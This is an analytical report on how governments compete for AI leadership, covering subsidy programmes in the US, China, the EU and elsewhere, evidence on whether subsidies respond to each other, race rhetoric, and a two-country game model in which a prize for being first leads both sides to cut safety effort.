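# State competition for AI leadership: first-mover payoffs, subsidy races and safety investment

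## What governments are competing for, and with what money

Several governments treat leadership in advanced artificial intelligence as a national goal and spend public money to reach it. The United States and China are ahead, and the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates run their own programmes. Most of the money goes to compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that AI models run on. A smaller part goes to the firms that build frontier models, which are models at or near the highest general capability yet reached.

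The worry that this competition makes AI less safe rests on a chain of claims:

1. Whoever reaches some level of AI first gains much more than whoever comes second.
2. Governments believe this and spend because of it.
3. When one government raises its support, others raise theirs in response.
4. The money changes what firms do, so that they build more than they otherwise would, or build it somewhere else.
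5. Developers in that faster or relocated industry put less money and time into safety.

Any of these claims can be false while the others hold. Governments may be competing for a prize that does not exist, or spending for other reasons, such as jobs or fear of depending on foreign suppliers. Subsidies may rise together because one event, such as the release of ChatGPT, alarmed every government at once. Firms may take public money for plants they would have built anyway. Public money could also raise spending on safety, if a government pays for safety work or makes it a condition of support. If any one of the claims is false, the argument about subsidies fails, but that would not make AI safe, since firms also race each other without state help.

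A first-mover advantage is a lasting gain that comes from being the first to develop or deploy a technology. A firm that leads for six months and then loses its customers has no first-mover advantage, because its gain did not last. Neither does a firm that stays on top because it has better engineers, since being first did not cause its gain. The prize gap, which is the difference between the payoffs of arriving first and second, gives a competitor reason to hurry. If first place is worth 100 and second place 90, a laggard loses little by spending another half-year on testing, but if second place is worth nothing, the same delay may lose it the whole payoff.

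Industrial policy is government action meant to change which industries grow and where, through grants, tax relief, loans, equity, procurement or cheap inputs. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology firms, also counts export controls as AI industrial policy, but it is clearer to treat those separately because they work by slowing a rival. In a subsidy race, governments raise support for an industry in response to each other's support. It is hard to show that one government is responding to another. China's chip programme began in 2014, eight years before the American chip law of 2022, so its newest fund may not be a response to that law, even though Bork notes in *China is investing significantly more money in its chip industry* that the two are about the same size.

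Safety investment means the money, compute, staff and time that go into lowering the chance that an AI system causes serious harm. Time is included because a month of testing before a release costs a developer a month of sales. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who did not choose the action that caused it. For example, a developer that skips a test saves the whole price of the test but bears only part of the damage if the system fails. A spillover is knowledge or a cost reduction that others get without paying for it. The Chinese firm Alibaba publishes the trained parameters of its Qwen models, making them open-weight models that anyone can run and alter. Xu, Wang and colleagues, in the November 2026 version of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, cite an August 2026 count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen. Spillovers on that scale narrow the prize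 gap, because whoever comes second gets much of the leader's work for free.

### The forms that support takes

A grant is money that the recipient does not have to repay. Under the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 US chip law, the Commerce Department awarded the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC up to $6.6 billion towards three plants in Arizona, to be paid as the plants reach milestones. The same law created a tax credit worth 25% of what firms invest in chip plants, and Congress raised the rate to 35% in 2025. Such a credit has no ceiling on its total cost, which depends on how much firms build. Lists of headline sums therefore tend to omit it, even where it costs the treasury more than the grants do.

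When a government makes a loan, the subsidy is only the difference between the interest it charges and what a bank would have charged. In November 2025 the US Energy Department lent $1 billion to the power company Constellation, which is restarting a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island to supply Microsoft. If the interest rate were two percentage points below the market rate, the subsidy would be worth about $20 million a year.

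An equity stake makes the state a part-owner that shares in a firm's gains and losses. The Chinese city of Hefei invested 10 million yuan in the memory-chip firm CXMT in 2016, when it had no products or customers, according to City News Service's *China Industrial Support Turns to Equity Investment From Cash Splash*. CXMT later raised $8.6 billion on the Shanghai stock exchange. In August 2025, the US government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, but most of that was grant money it had already promised to Intel, so adding the grants to the stake would count the same money twice.

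Some government support comes as cheaper electricity or computing power rather than cash. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Chinese provinces, including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, had cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that run on Chinese chips. According to a New York Times account relayed by enikos.gr's *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, the municipal government gives firms in a technology park outside Beijing free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars. The EU provides public compute through a network of 19 "AI factories", supercomputing sites that offer free help to small firms.

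In procurement, finally, the state is a customer. The EU has chosen this approach for its largest AI project, the AI gigafactories, which are data centres several times the size of the AI factories. Under the plan in EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), the EU's supercomputing body and member states will buy computing time from the sites as an "anchor customer". The operators have to raise the construction capital themselves, using the purchase contract to persuade investors.

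### The main programmes in late 2026

A billion in loans is a much smaller subsidy than a billion in grants, so adding different kinds of support together does not give a meaningful total. It also matters whether a sum has been "announced" (an official has named it), "committed" (a law, budget or contract binds someone to pay it) or "spent" (it has left the public account).

In the table below, the sums for the Chinese funds come from Wang's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, the total for the American chip law from Bork, and the European ceiling from Foo's *EU aims for seven AI gigafactories with €10 billion plan*. The figures for the UK, Japan, South Korea, India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE are what each government or state company put forward at launch, in 2024 or 2025. They may have changed since, and they are a poor guide to actual spending.

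| Government | Programme | Sum | Period | Form | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CHIPS and Science Act | About $53bn | From 2022 | Mainly grants and research money | Committed, partly spent |
| United States | Tax credit for chip plants | 35% of investment, no ceiling | From 2022, at 25% until the 2025 change | Tax credit | Committed; cost depends on claims |
| China | Chip funds ("Big Fund" I, II and III) | 138.7bn, 204bn and 344bn yuan ($21.8bn, $29bn and $47.5bn) | 2014, 2019 and 2024 | Equity | First phase invested, third committed |
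| China | National AI Industry Investment Fund | 60bn yuan ($8.2bn) | From January 2025 | Equity in young firms | Committed |
| China | National venture capital guidance fund | 100bn yuan ($14bn) | From 2025 | Equity, through three regional funds | Committed; over 25 deals signed |
| China, central and local | Government guidance funds, all sectors | 7.7tn yuan ($1.1tn) | Two decades | Mainly equity | Committed |
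| EU | AI factories | 19 sites | Under way | Public compute | Partly spent |
| EU | AI gigafactories | Up to €10bn ($11.5bn) | From 2027 | Procurement of compute | About €1bn of EU money committed |
| United Kingdom | AI Opportunities Action Plan | £2bn | To about 2030 | Public compute, support for firms | Committed in the 2025 Spending Review |
| Japan | Support frame for AI and chips | Over ¥10tn (about $65bn) | To fiscal 2030 | Grants, equity, loan guarantees | Announced; budgets fund it year by year |
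| South Korea | National Growth Fund | 150tn won (about $100bn), some 30tn of it for AI | Five years from late 2025 | Equity and loans | Announced; half is to come from private and bank money |
| India | IndiaAI Mission | 103.7bn rupees (about $1.25bn) | Five years from March 2024 | Cheap compute, funding for start-ups | Committed by cabinet decision |
| Saudi Arabia | Venture fund of the state AI company Humain | $10bn | From 2025 | Equity | Announced |
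| UAE | Abu Dhabi's government digital strategy | 13bn dirhams ($3.5bn) | 2025–2027 | Procurement | Announced |

The money in the chip rows covers chips of every kind, including those for cars and phones. The 7.7 trillion yuan in Chinese guidance funds covers every sector the government favours and overlaps with the funds listed above it. Gulf money is hard to place in a national race because much of it is invested abroad. For example, the Emirati state investor MGX was among the first backers of Stargate, the American firm OpenAI's data-centre venture.

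The headline figure for the EU's AI gigafactories is much larger than the sum firmly committed. The Commission's €30 billion includes €20 billion of private money it hopes to attract, which leaves €10 billion of public money. According to InfoCom's *Γιατί η Ελλάδα βάζει 350 εκατ. ευρώ στην κούρσα των AI Gigafactories* (2026), the call for tenders caps the EU's own share in the first phase at €100 million for each of four smaller sites and €200 million for each of three larger ones. The second phase allows up to €400 million and €800 million each for expansion. These caps total €1 billion for the first phase and €4 billion for the second. The first total matches what Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes as the only firm EU commitment. The rest depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and which member states have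 yet to agree.

National governments would have to provide the other €5 billion, since their commitments must at least match the EU's. Eighteen of the 27 have pledged about €3 billion between them, according to a Politico report cited in Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*. The Dutch government wrote in March that its budget had no room. Greece has gone furthest in paying out money, transferring €350 million to EuroHPC on 25 August. No gigafactory can receive any of it yet, and EuroHPC may use it for other projects if no Greek bid succeeds. Brussels has since moved the deadline for one of the two lots from 12 November to 30 December, as El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports. It expects to pick winners in early 2027, so at the end of 2026 the EU's flagship AI subsidy has not yet paid for any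 computing.

The 344 billion yuan of China's Big Fund III is the registered capital of an investment company, and most of it does not come from the state budget. The finance ministry holds 17%, or 60 billion yuan, according to company records in The Star's *China sets up third fund with US$47.5bil to boost semiconductor sector* (2024). State banks and state enterprises supply much of the remainder. Managers then invest the money in firms over several years. According to Wang, managers of national funds rarely invest directly and instead leave the choice to regional funds or private venture firms, which is one reason a fund's founding date doesn't show how fast its money is spent. The best figure for money that has reached AI companies is an estimate by economists, also from the New York Times account, of more than $184 billion from state-guided funds between 2000 and 2023. That estimate covers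 24 years and uses a broad definition of an AI firm.

### Public money beside private money

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend more in 2026 than most of these governments have promised for a decade. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the firms' latest guidance to $720–740 billion of capital expenditure for the year. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts the total at nearly three times the level of two years earlier. The total includes warehouses and offices as well as data centres, and the firms spend it in many countries, but most of it goes to AI.

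At that rate the four firms spend about $2 billion a day. They would spend the equivalent of the whole CHIPS and Science Act in less than four weeks, Big Fund III in a little over three weeks, and China's dedicated AI fund in four days. The €10 billion that the EU hopes to raise for its gigafactories equals about six days of their spending, and the €1 billion it has committed equals a little over half a day. Between January and October the firms raised their combined plans for 2026 by some $80 billion or more, an increase larger than the American chip law. The comparison is similar for hardware. Open Future lists minimum sizes of 75,000 and 100,000 advanced AI chips for the two kinds of gigafactory, or 600,000 across all seven. International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* reports that Oracle, a smaller builder than any of the four, delivered more than 300,000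 graphics processors to customers in its latest quarter.

Direct federal spending is therefore unlikely to determine how fast frontier AI advances in the United States. Spread over five years, the CHIPS money comes to an annual amount of about 1.5% of what the four firms plan to spend in 2026, and it goes to chip plants. Even doubling it would be a smaller change than the firms' quarterly revisions to their plans. The federal government can also influence AI through other means, such as permits, export rules, tax law and military contracts, and some of these may matter more than any item in the table.

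China differs because private money is scarcer there. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reports that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the committed capital that a data provider tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. Foreign investors have largely left. Wang puts their presence at 54.8% of Chinese venture deal value in 2018 and roughly 20% in 2023. Where the state is the main source of capital for a young chip or robotics firm, a change in state funding decides whether the firm exists. This does not mean the money is well spent. Wang also reports that some 80,000 Chinese AI companies dissolved or deregistered in two years, which she reads as a sign of industrial policy at work and others read as a bubble.

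In Europe the effect depends on whether public purchases bring in private investors who would otherwise stay away. The Commission expects two private euros for each public one. If half of that private money would have gone into European data centres anyway, each public euro adds only one private euro. Part of the gain will also go abroad because the chips will be American (Stan 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*), so a European subsidy for catching up partly pays the leader's suppliers.

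Even where public money is large enough to matter, the firm that receives it may not be the one that benefits. Xu and colleagues show this in an economic model with a developer that licenses an AI model, a second firm that adapts it for users, and a rival developer that arrives later. The second firm learns to adapt an AI model cheaply by using it, so the developer may keep its fee low at first to retain that firm as a customer. If a government pays part of the fee, the extra use can make a high fee the better choice for the developer, which may then raise the fee by more than the subsidy and share less technical information. For example, if the fee is 10 and the subsidy is 2, the fee might rise to 13, and the customer that the government meant to help would pay 11. Under other conditions, a small subsidy benefits everyone in the economic model. The analysis covers firms and a subsidy for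 using AI, so it doesn't show how states respond to each other, but it is a good reason not to equate a sum in the table with a change in the industry.

The balance between public and private money could also shift quickly. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* finds that the four firms above and Oracle spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations brought in. In a Bank of America survey this November, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big data-centre builders to announce a spending cut within six months. If private spending fell sharply, the programmes in the table would make up a larger share of the remaining spending, and governments that had tied their standing to AI would face pressure to cover the shortfall.

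Developers and governments spend far less on safety research and testing than on data centres, so a billion dollars that would make little difference to construction could change safety work a great deal. If governments choose to spend on safety, they therefore have more power over how carefully firms build AI than over how much of it they build.

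## What governments say and do about being first

If governments spend on AI because they expect whoever arrives first to gain most, their stated reasons and their purchases should both reflect that belief. Neither is good evidence alone. A minister who wants money from parliament has a strong incentive to call the project a race, and a government might subsidise a chip plant to win that race, to stop relying on Taiwan or to open a factory in a marginal constituency.

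### Five motives and what each predicts

A government that expects a prize for coming first should spend its money on the largest training runs, the best chips and the few firms that might get there first. It should move quickly and keep what it learns secret from rivals. A government with no chance of winning should stay out, because on this view a country gains little from coming second and nothing from coming tenth.

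Governments that fear depending on foreign suppliers are likely to spend on AI even if they don't expect to be first. They want chips, computing power and models that no foreign government can cut off, and a model a year behind the best may be good enough for them. If this fear drives their spending, the money would likely go to products they import from few countries or from unfriendly ones.

A government that feels militarily insecure has reason to care about its position relative to a particular rival, even if AI never earns anyone a profit. That government would likely spend on technology with military uses and try to slow the rival down. This motive is hard to separate from the prize for being first, since a general who fears an enemy breakthrough also fears coming second. But armies gain a good deal from using existing models, which need not be the first of their kind. *The Great AI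 Game* (Späth 2026), an analysis written in cooperation with the Austrian defence ministry, describes how American planners used a targeting system running on Anthropic's Claude to help select more than 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours in February 2026.

If jobs and lobbying drive the spending, we would expect governments to favour established firms and time the money around elections, and firms to use whatever argument wins them funding. If imitation or status drives it, we would expect countries with very different economies to launch similar programmes in quick succession and to set targets for their place in international rankings.

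A government can have all five motives at once, and its defence and industry ministries may rank them differently. The useful evidence is spending that only one of the motives explains.

### The race as Washington describes it

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by claiming that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The reason it gives is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. This is an argument for being largest, and it supports being first only if arriving first is how a country comes to have the largest ecosystem. The opening passage doesn't argue for that step. It does compare AI to the space race, where the gain from being first was mostly prestige.

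The administration used the same language before and after. Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes Trump's order of January 2025, which set out to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, competitiveness and national security. In its legislative framework of March 2026, the White House asked Congress to stop states from acting against the "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance", according to the Hoover Institution historian Ferguson in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026). Two months later Trump postponed an order on voluntary testing of new models because, he told reporters, it might get in the way of America's lead over China.

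Washington's largest AI-related programme, however, pays for chip plants, and private firms finance frontier AI development. Washington may still be motivated by the prize for being first, because an official who believes in that prize may well conclude that companies spending $2 billion a day need permission more than money. Axios (2025) read the Action Plan as giving industry permission to move as fast as it likes in the name of global competition.

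American chip exports are harder to reconcile with a winner-takes-all contest. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, one of the most powerful then available for AI, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. A government convinced that the winner takes everything would be very unlikely to sell such equipment to its closest rival. The sales could make sense if the government wants the largest ecosystem, because Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips stay inside an American system. Defenders of the sales argued along similar lines. That goal also fits an executive order to promote exports of the whole American "AI technology stack", which Trump signed on the day of the Action Plan and which is listed on the White House's *AI Action Plan* website.

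Industry groups also describe AI as a race. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collects praise from companies and trade groups, including the AI Innovation Association, which welcomed a plan to "win the AI race", and American Beverage, which represents soft-drink makers and applauded America's "continued leadership". Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that AI rules would hand China "global AI superiority". Ferguson cites a report that the fund raised more than $125 million in a year. These groups plainly find the race useful, but that doesn't show that officials talk about it because lobbyists asked them to. A politician who already feared China would welcome the same allies.

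### Whether China is racing for general AI

The Chinese government used first-mover language before the American government. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, opened its New Generation AI Development Plan by listing building a "first-mover advantage" in AI as one of the plan's purposes. It aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

The "AI Plus" policy, which the State Council issued in August 2025, sets adoption targets for AI devices and software agents of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It also aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. These are goals for diffusion, the spread of a technology from its developers to everyone else, and a country can meet the adoption targets with models that other countries invented.

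Americans who want a faster US AI programme often say that China is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI. Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI and that the first countries to exploit fast technological change can shift the balance of power.

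Some evidence supports them. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, called for attention to the development of general AI. The city of Beijing has had a policy on general AI since that spring and supports an institute devoted to it. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI company DeepSeek, has described AGI as its goal, and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu said in September 2025 that his company was aiming beyond it. William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University have argued for several years that Chinese institutes are also trying routes to general AI that do not rely on large language models, so counting only chips and chatbots would miss part of the effort.

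Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, disagrees in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argues that the claim that the Chinese state is sprinting towards superintelligence goes well beyond the evidence. The Chinese term in the Politburo statement can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI", which describes any chatbot. A company founder's ambitions are also weak evidence of government policy. The national AI fund is worth four days of the big American firms' capital spending, which would be strangely little for a government that expected the first AGI to settle the contest. Beijing also lets Alibaba and DeepSeek release strong open-weight models, which rivals can copy.

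Each of these points has an answer. American export controls limit how many advanced chips China can buy, so its leaders may stress diffusion because they lack the chips to race for the lead. Publishing models is a sensible tactic for a country that is behind, since free models reduce what the leader can charge. A secret programme wouldn't appear in a published plan. The last answer is weak because it would fit any evidence. The point about chips is stronger, because it implies that Chinese policy could change quickly if the shortage ended.

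The documents suggest that Beijing wants Chinese-made AI in use everywhere and is content for its companies to pursue AGI along the way, which is a narrower claim than either camp makes. A state project that pooled the country's best chips for one enormous training run would be a sign that the state itself was pursuing AGI, because it would be hard to explain as an effort to spread the use of AI.

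### Europe, Britain and the Gulf

Governments that are unlikely to lead at the frontier are a better test of the prize motive, which predicts that they should save their money, but they have not done so. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that global leadership was "still up for grabs", and her Commission's plan that April aimed to make Europe an "AI continent". The Commission also wants technological sovereignty, meaning less reliance on foreign technology, and its *Apply AI* strategy of October 2025 is mainly about getting European industry and public services to use AI.

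The British government took its aims from an action plan by the investor Matt Clifford, who urged it in January 2025 to make the country "an AI maker, not an AI taker". He wanted a new state unit to back national champions at the frontier, so the prize motive plays some part here. But he also warned that relying on systems other countries control was risky, and proposed a long programme to spread AI through the public sector.

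Gulf governments state their AI goals as rankings. The United Arab Emirates aims to be among the world's leading AI nations by 2031, and Saudi Arabia's 2020 strategy set a goal of ranking in the top 15 by 2030. Aiming for the top 15 makes sense for a country that wants international standing and an industry to support it after oil, but not if the winner takes everything.

Späth argues that there are two contests. He thinks AI is "first-past-the-post" between the United States and China, meaning that only the winner counts. Other states cannot secure their own supply at every level, from chip-making machines to models, however much they spend, so they can only choose which dependencies to accept. He also observes that open models have repeatedly closed most of the gap to the frontier within months, so a country can have strong AI without building the strongest. If he is right about that pattern,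 it also weakens his claim that only the winner counts between the United States and China, since China benefits from the same catching-up.

He also thinks that most states misread their position and prepare for a frontier contest they can't win. If he is right, that would be evidence for imitation. The EU's planned gigafactories show how hard it is to tell imitation from fear of dependence. They would give Europe computing power on its own soil, as a government worried about dependence would want, but they would run on American chips, so Europe would depend on foreign hardware instead of foreign data centres.

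### How often one subsidy follows another

In *The Return of Industrial Policy in Data*, Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues (2024) used the dates of subsidies to measure how often China, the EU and the United States follow each other. Their data came from the Global Trade Alert, which logs government measures favouring domestic firms over foreign ones. For each product that one of the three subsidised between January 2021 and December 2023, they checked whether either of the other two introduced a subsidy for the same product within 6, 12 or 24 months.

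| First subsidy | Later subsidy | Within 6 months | Within 12 months | Within 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | EU | 84% | 93% | 98% |
| China | United States | 71% | 82% | 93% |
| EU | China | 48% | 66% | 74% |
| EU | United States | 65% | 72% | 79% |
| United States | China | 37% | 55% | 60% |
| United States | EU | 70% | 74% | 79% |

The average across the six pairs at 12 months is 73.8%. This figure has become the standard evidence for a subsidy race, but it is weaker than it looks because these governments subsidise many products all the time. If American subsidies for a product arrived at random, once every nine months on average, the chance of at least one in any given year would be 74%, whatever China did. The averages for 6 and 24 months, about 63% and 81%, do not quite fit this assumption, which would give 49% and 93%. Quick reactions to rivals could explain the difference,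 but so could governments supporting some products constantly and others hardly ever.

Global Trade Alert itself raises the possibility of coincidence when it presents similar figures for low-carbon technology, and asks what evidence would support it. It would help to know how often a government subsidises a product in years when no rival has just done so. If that rate were also near 74%, the matching would not be evidence that governments respond to each other. The EU's rates in the table suggest that this comparison matters. They are the highest for any follower, but they pool 27 national governments with Brussels, so they would be high even if none of those governments paid attention to China.

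Common shocks also distort the count, because it treats governments' responses to the same event as responses to each other. In *Industrial Policy Is Adapting to Crises, but Remains Hard to Implement Effectively*, Jakubik, Jaumotte and colleagues (2026) found at least 305 industrial-policy measures that governments attributed to the war in the Middle East in its first two months. Some of those governments may also have been responding to each other, but the war is enough to explain the measures.

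The successor study deals with part of this. Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *Industrial Policy Since the Great Financial Crisis*, assembled 34,248 measures from 2009 to 2023 and estimated an equation of this form:

ΔIP(c,p,t) = α(c,t) + γ(p,t) + θ(c,p) + β·X(c,p,t−1) + ε

The left side is the change in the number of measures that country c has in force for product p in year t. α controls for anything that affects all of a country's policies in a given year, such as an election. γ controls for anything that affects a product in every country that year, such as a global chip shortage, and θ controls for a country's lasting preference for a particular industry. X contains the previous year's values of the suspected causes, including the measures that other countries apply to the same product, with more weight on big exporters.

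The coefficient on other countries' measures was −0.31 for 2009–2015, so governments tended to do less where foreign exporters already had support. It turned positive in the 2015–2021 window and reached +0.45 for 2017–2023. This is better evidence of reaction than the 73.8%, because γ removes everything common to a product in a year, so a worldwide shock to a product can't produce the result. But after that removal, other countries' measures differ from one country to the next only because each country is left out of its own sum. The estimate therefore uses only a small part of the variation in the data, and that part is tied to each country's own earlier policy.

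Other coefficients are more direct evidence of motive. Until about 2018, governments gave less support to products they imported from geopolitical rivals, but in recent years they have given more. The change comes from emerging and developing economies, few of which could hope to lead in advanced technology. They also give more support, in every period, to products they import from a small number of countries. Fear of dependence would explain both results, although a desire for a share of a concentrated, high-profit industry would also explain the second.

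The two studies disagree about lobbying. Using data for 2023, Evenett and colleagues found more measures in sectors where a country was already a strong exporter, and more in countries with an upcoming election. They took both as signs of domestic politics. The longer study finds that support has shifted since about 2020 towards products in which countries are weak. The results may be compatible, since the first study compares industries with each other and the second follows the same industry over time. Established firms could still receive most of the support while new ones receive a growing share.

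Newer counts show more matching. Martín Espejo (2026), in *Industrial Policy as Market-Shaping Competition*, extends the records to 2024 and measures the share of each economy's subsidies that came within a year of a rival's subsidy for the same product. In 2009–2016 the share was between a third and two-thirds, and since 2020 it has often exceeded 60–80%. But the annual number of measures in his data also rose, from about 1,100 before 2020 to nearly 1,900. If governments chose products at random, without reacting to each other, an increase of that size would still raise a matching rate of 50% to about 70%. He suggests that governments see first-mover advantages and are therefore afraid to wait. The pattern is consistent with this, but the study does not test it. The records classify motives as competitiveness, climate, security of supply or national security, so a government's wish to be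 first would be counted under competitiveness and could not be identified separately. Since 2020 that category has lost ground to national security in the United States, but it remains the largest in China.

*Subsidising the Chokepoint* (Martín Espejo, 2026) reports that 98% of Chinese subsidy measures in 2025–26 covered at least one advanced or dual-use (civilian and military) product. The share was 76% in the United States and 70% in the EU, up from 33% and 50% respectively in 2009–2016. A measure counts if it covers even one such product, so these figures overstate how narrowly governments target their subsidies. The matching studies barely capture AI itself because they identify products by customs code. Those codes cover AI chips but not AI models, and they may not capture a discount on a data centre's electricity bill.

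A government's motive is easier to see when historians or officials can trace a single response. According to Martín Espejo, the EU's turn to strategic subsidies owed most to the American Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, because Europeans feared that its tax credits would draw clean-technology investment across the Atlantic. Brussels was responding to an actual subsidy, and it wanted to keep factories in Europe.

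### Whether talk of a race makes the race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing. Officials who think they are behind will resist delay and treat safety work and foreign researchers as obstacles. Such talk can also start a race. One government announces a race, another concludes that the first means to use a lead against it and raises its own spending, and the first cites that spending as proof. Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 paper applies the argument to AGI, arguing that if Washington launches an all-out effort because of a Chinese sprint that does not exist, Beijing will have good reason to begin one.

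Whether talk of a race can help cause one depends on what each government would prefer if it trusted the other. Suppose each scores 4 if both are careful and 2 if both hurry. If only one hurries, it scores 3 and the careful one scores 0. Each government then does better by being careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will hurry is below one in three. In this case, a few alarming speeches could push both into a race that neither wants. If hurrying alone scores 5 instead of 3, each government does better by hurrying whatever it expects of the other, and reassuring speeches change nothing. The effect of language therefore depends on the size of the prize, or on how large governments believe it is. Race talk can also do harm by making the prize seem larger.

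The "missile gap" shows how a false belief about a rival can affect policy even after it is corrected. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 missiles, and the United States turned out to be ahead. Kennedy's administration still continued with a large missile programme.

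Sceptics reply that the rivalry has causes other than rhetoric, and the timing strongly supports them. In 2009–2016, before AI-race rhetoric was common, 85% of China's subsidy measures already covered advanced or dual-use products, by Martín Espejo's count. China's main chip fund dates from 2014. The United States put the telecoms company Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019 and restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Those acts would have alarmed Beijing however mildly American officials described them. Cooperation doesn't require kinder language either. Ferguson accepts that the two powers are in a barely controlled race and argues for arms control modelled on the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow signed treaties while still calling each other enemies.

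This evidence shows that rivalry over technology came before the rhetoric, but the rhetoric may still be harmful, because a government can be a rival without being in a hurry. In May 2026, for example, Trump put off a voluntary testing order that would have delayed developers' releases somewhat. After invoking the lead over China, he signed a weaker version on 2 June, which asks some companies to submit powerful models for government review 30 days before release. Politico's reporting, which Ferguson cites, attributes the delay to opposition from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. The race may have been the reason or only the excuse. Either way, invoking it could help delay and weaken a modest safety measure, even if China was not rushing to get ahead.

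### The motives against the record

Fear of dependence explains the most about government spending on AI, mainly because it explains why governments that cannot win the race still spend. The best evidence that governments spend to win the prize for being first is in American and early Chinese documents, but what those two governments have bought supports this explanation much less.

| Motive | What it predicts | Observations that fit | Observations that do not fit |
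|---|---|---|---|
| A prize for the first | Frontier spending by states that could win; secrecy; states that cannot win stay out | US "race" and "dominance" language; China's 2017 plan; British support for frontier champions | Spending by states with little chance of leading; US chip sales to China; open-weight Chinese models; AI Plus targets for adoption |
| Fear of foreign suppliers | Spending also by states that cannot win; support for products with few or unfriendly sources | China's chip funds; EU sovereignty aims; more support for imports from rivals, led by poorer economies | European sites that will run on American chips |
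| Military insecurity | Support for dual-use technology; measures to slow a rival | US export controls; rising share of subsidies that cover dual-use products; national-security reasons since 2020 | US chip sales to China; AI Plus emphasis on consumption and public services |
| Jobs and lobbying | Money for established firms; more measures before elections; firms adopt race language | Strong exporters and pre-election governments had more measures in 2023; industry praise for the Action Plan; EU response to US tax credits | Shift since about 2020 towards products in which countries are weak |
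| Imitation or status | Similar programmes in unlike countries; targets set as ranks | Gulf ranking goals; the space-race comparison; high rates of matched subsidies, if they exceed chance | China's chip support began years before its rivals' |

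## Models of racing: when a prize for being first lowers safety

Policy documents and subsidy records leave it unclear how far governments believe in a prize for being first. Economists and political scientists have built models that assume a government does believe in one, then calculate how much better winning must be than losing before the government gains by cutting safety. Because the results are derived from assumptions, they can't show that a race is under way, but they do identify the conditions that would make one dangerous.

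### A game between two countries

The simplest of these models comes from RAND, an American research organisation. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, describe two countries that each choose between a normal pace of development and an accelerated pace with less effort on lowering risk. They choose once, at the same time, and exactly one of them develops AGI. Four numbers describe their situation:

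- A is the payoff of the country that gets there first.
- B is the payoff of the other country, which comes from adopting what the first one built.
- x is the chance that a cautious country still comes first against an accelerating one. It lies between zero and one half.
- c is the cost that both countries bear if either accelerates, whether from misuse, loss of control of the AI or a war between great powers.

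The prize gap is A − B. If both countries are cautious, each has an even chance of coming first and expects (A + B)/2. If one accelerates alone, it comes first with probability 1 − x and expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting the first expression from the second gives its gain from accelerating:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

A country therefore gains by accelerating against a cautious rival when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. The first bracket is the improvement in the country's odds, and multiplying it by the prize gap, A − B, gives the value of that improvement.

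If its rival is already accelerating, a country expects xA + (1 − x)B − c if it stays cautious and (A + B)/2 − c if it accelerates too. Accelerating therefore adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to its expected payoff, which is positive whenever first place is worth more than second. The cost c cancels because the rival has already imposed it on both countries.

Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3. The gain from better odds is 0.2 × 60 = 12, and each country's expected payoffs are as follows.

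| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | 70 | 70 |
| Accelerate | Cautious | 72 | 67 |
| Cautious | Accelerate | 48 | 43 |
| Accelerate | Accelerate | 60 | 55 |

When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whether its rival is cautious (72 rather than 70) or accelerates (60 rather than 48). Both therefore accelerate and get 60 each, although they would get 70 each if both were cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be cautious is worth little, because each country would gain by breaking it even if it were sure that the other would keep it.

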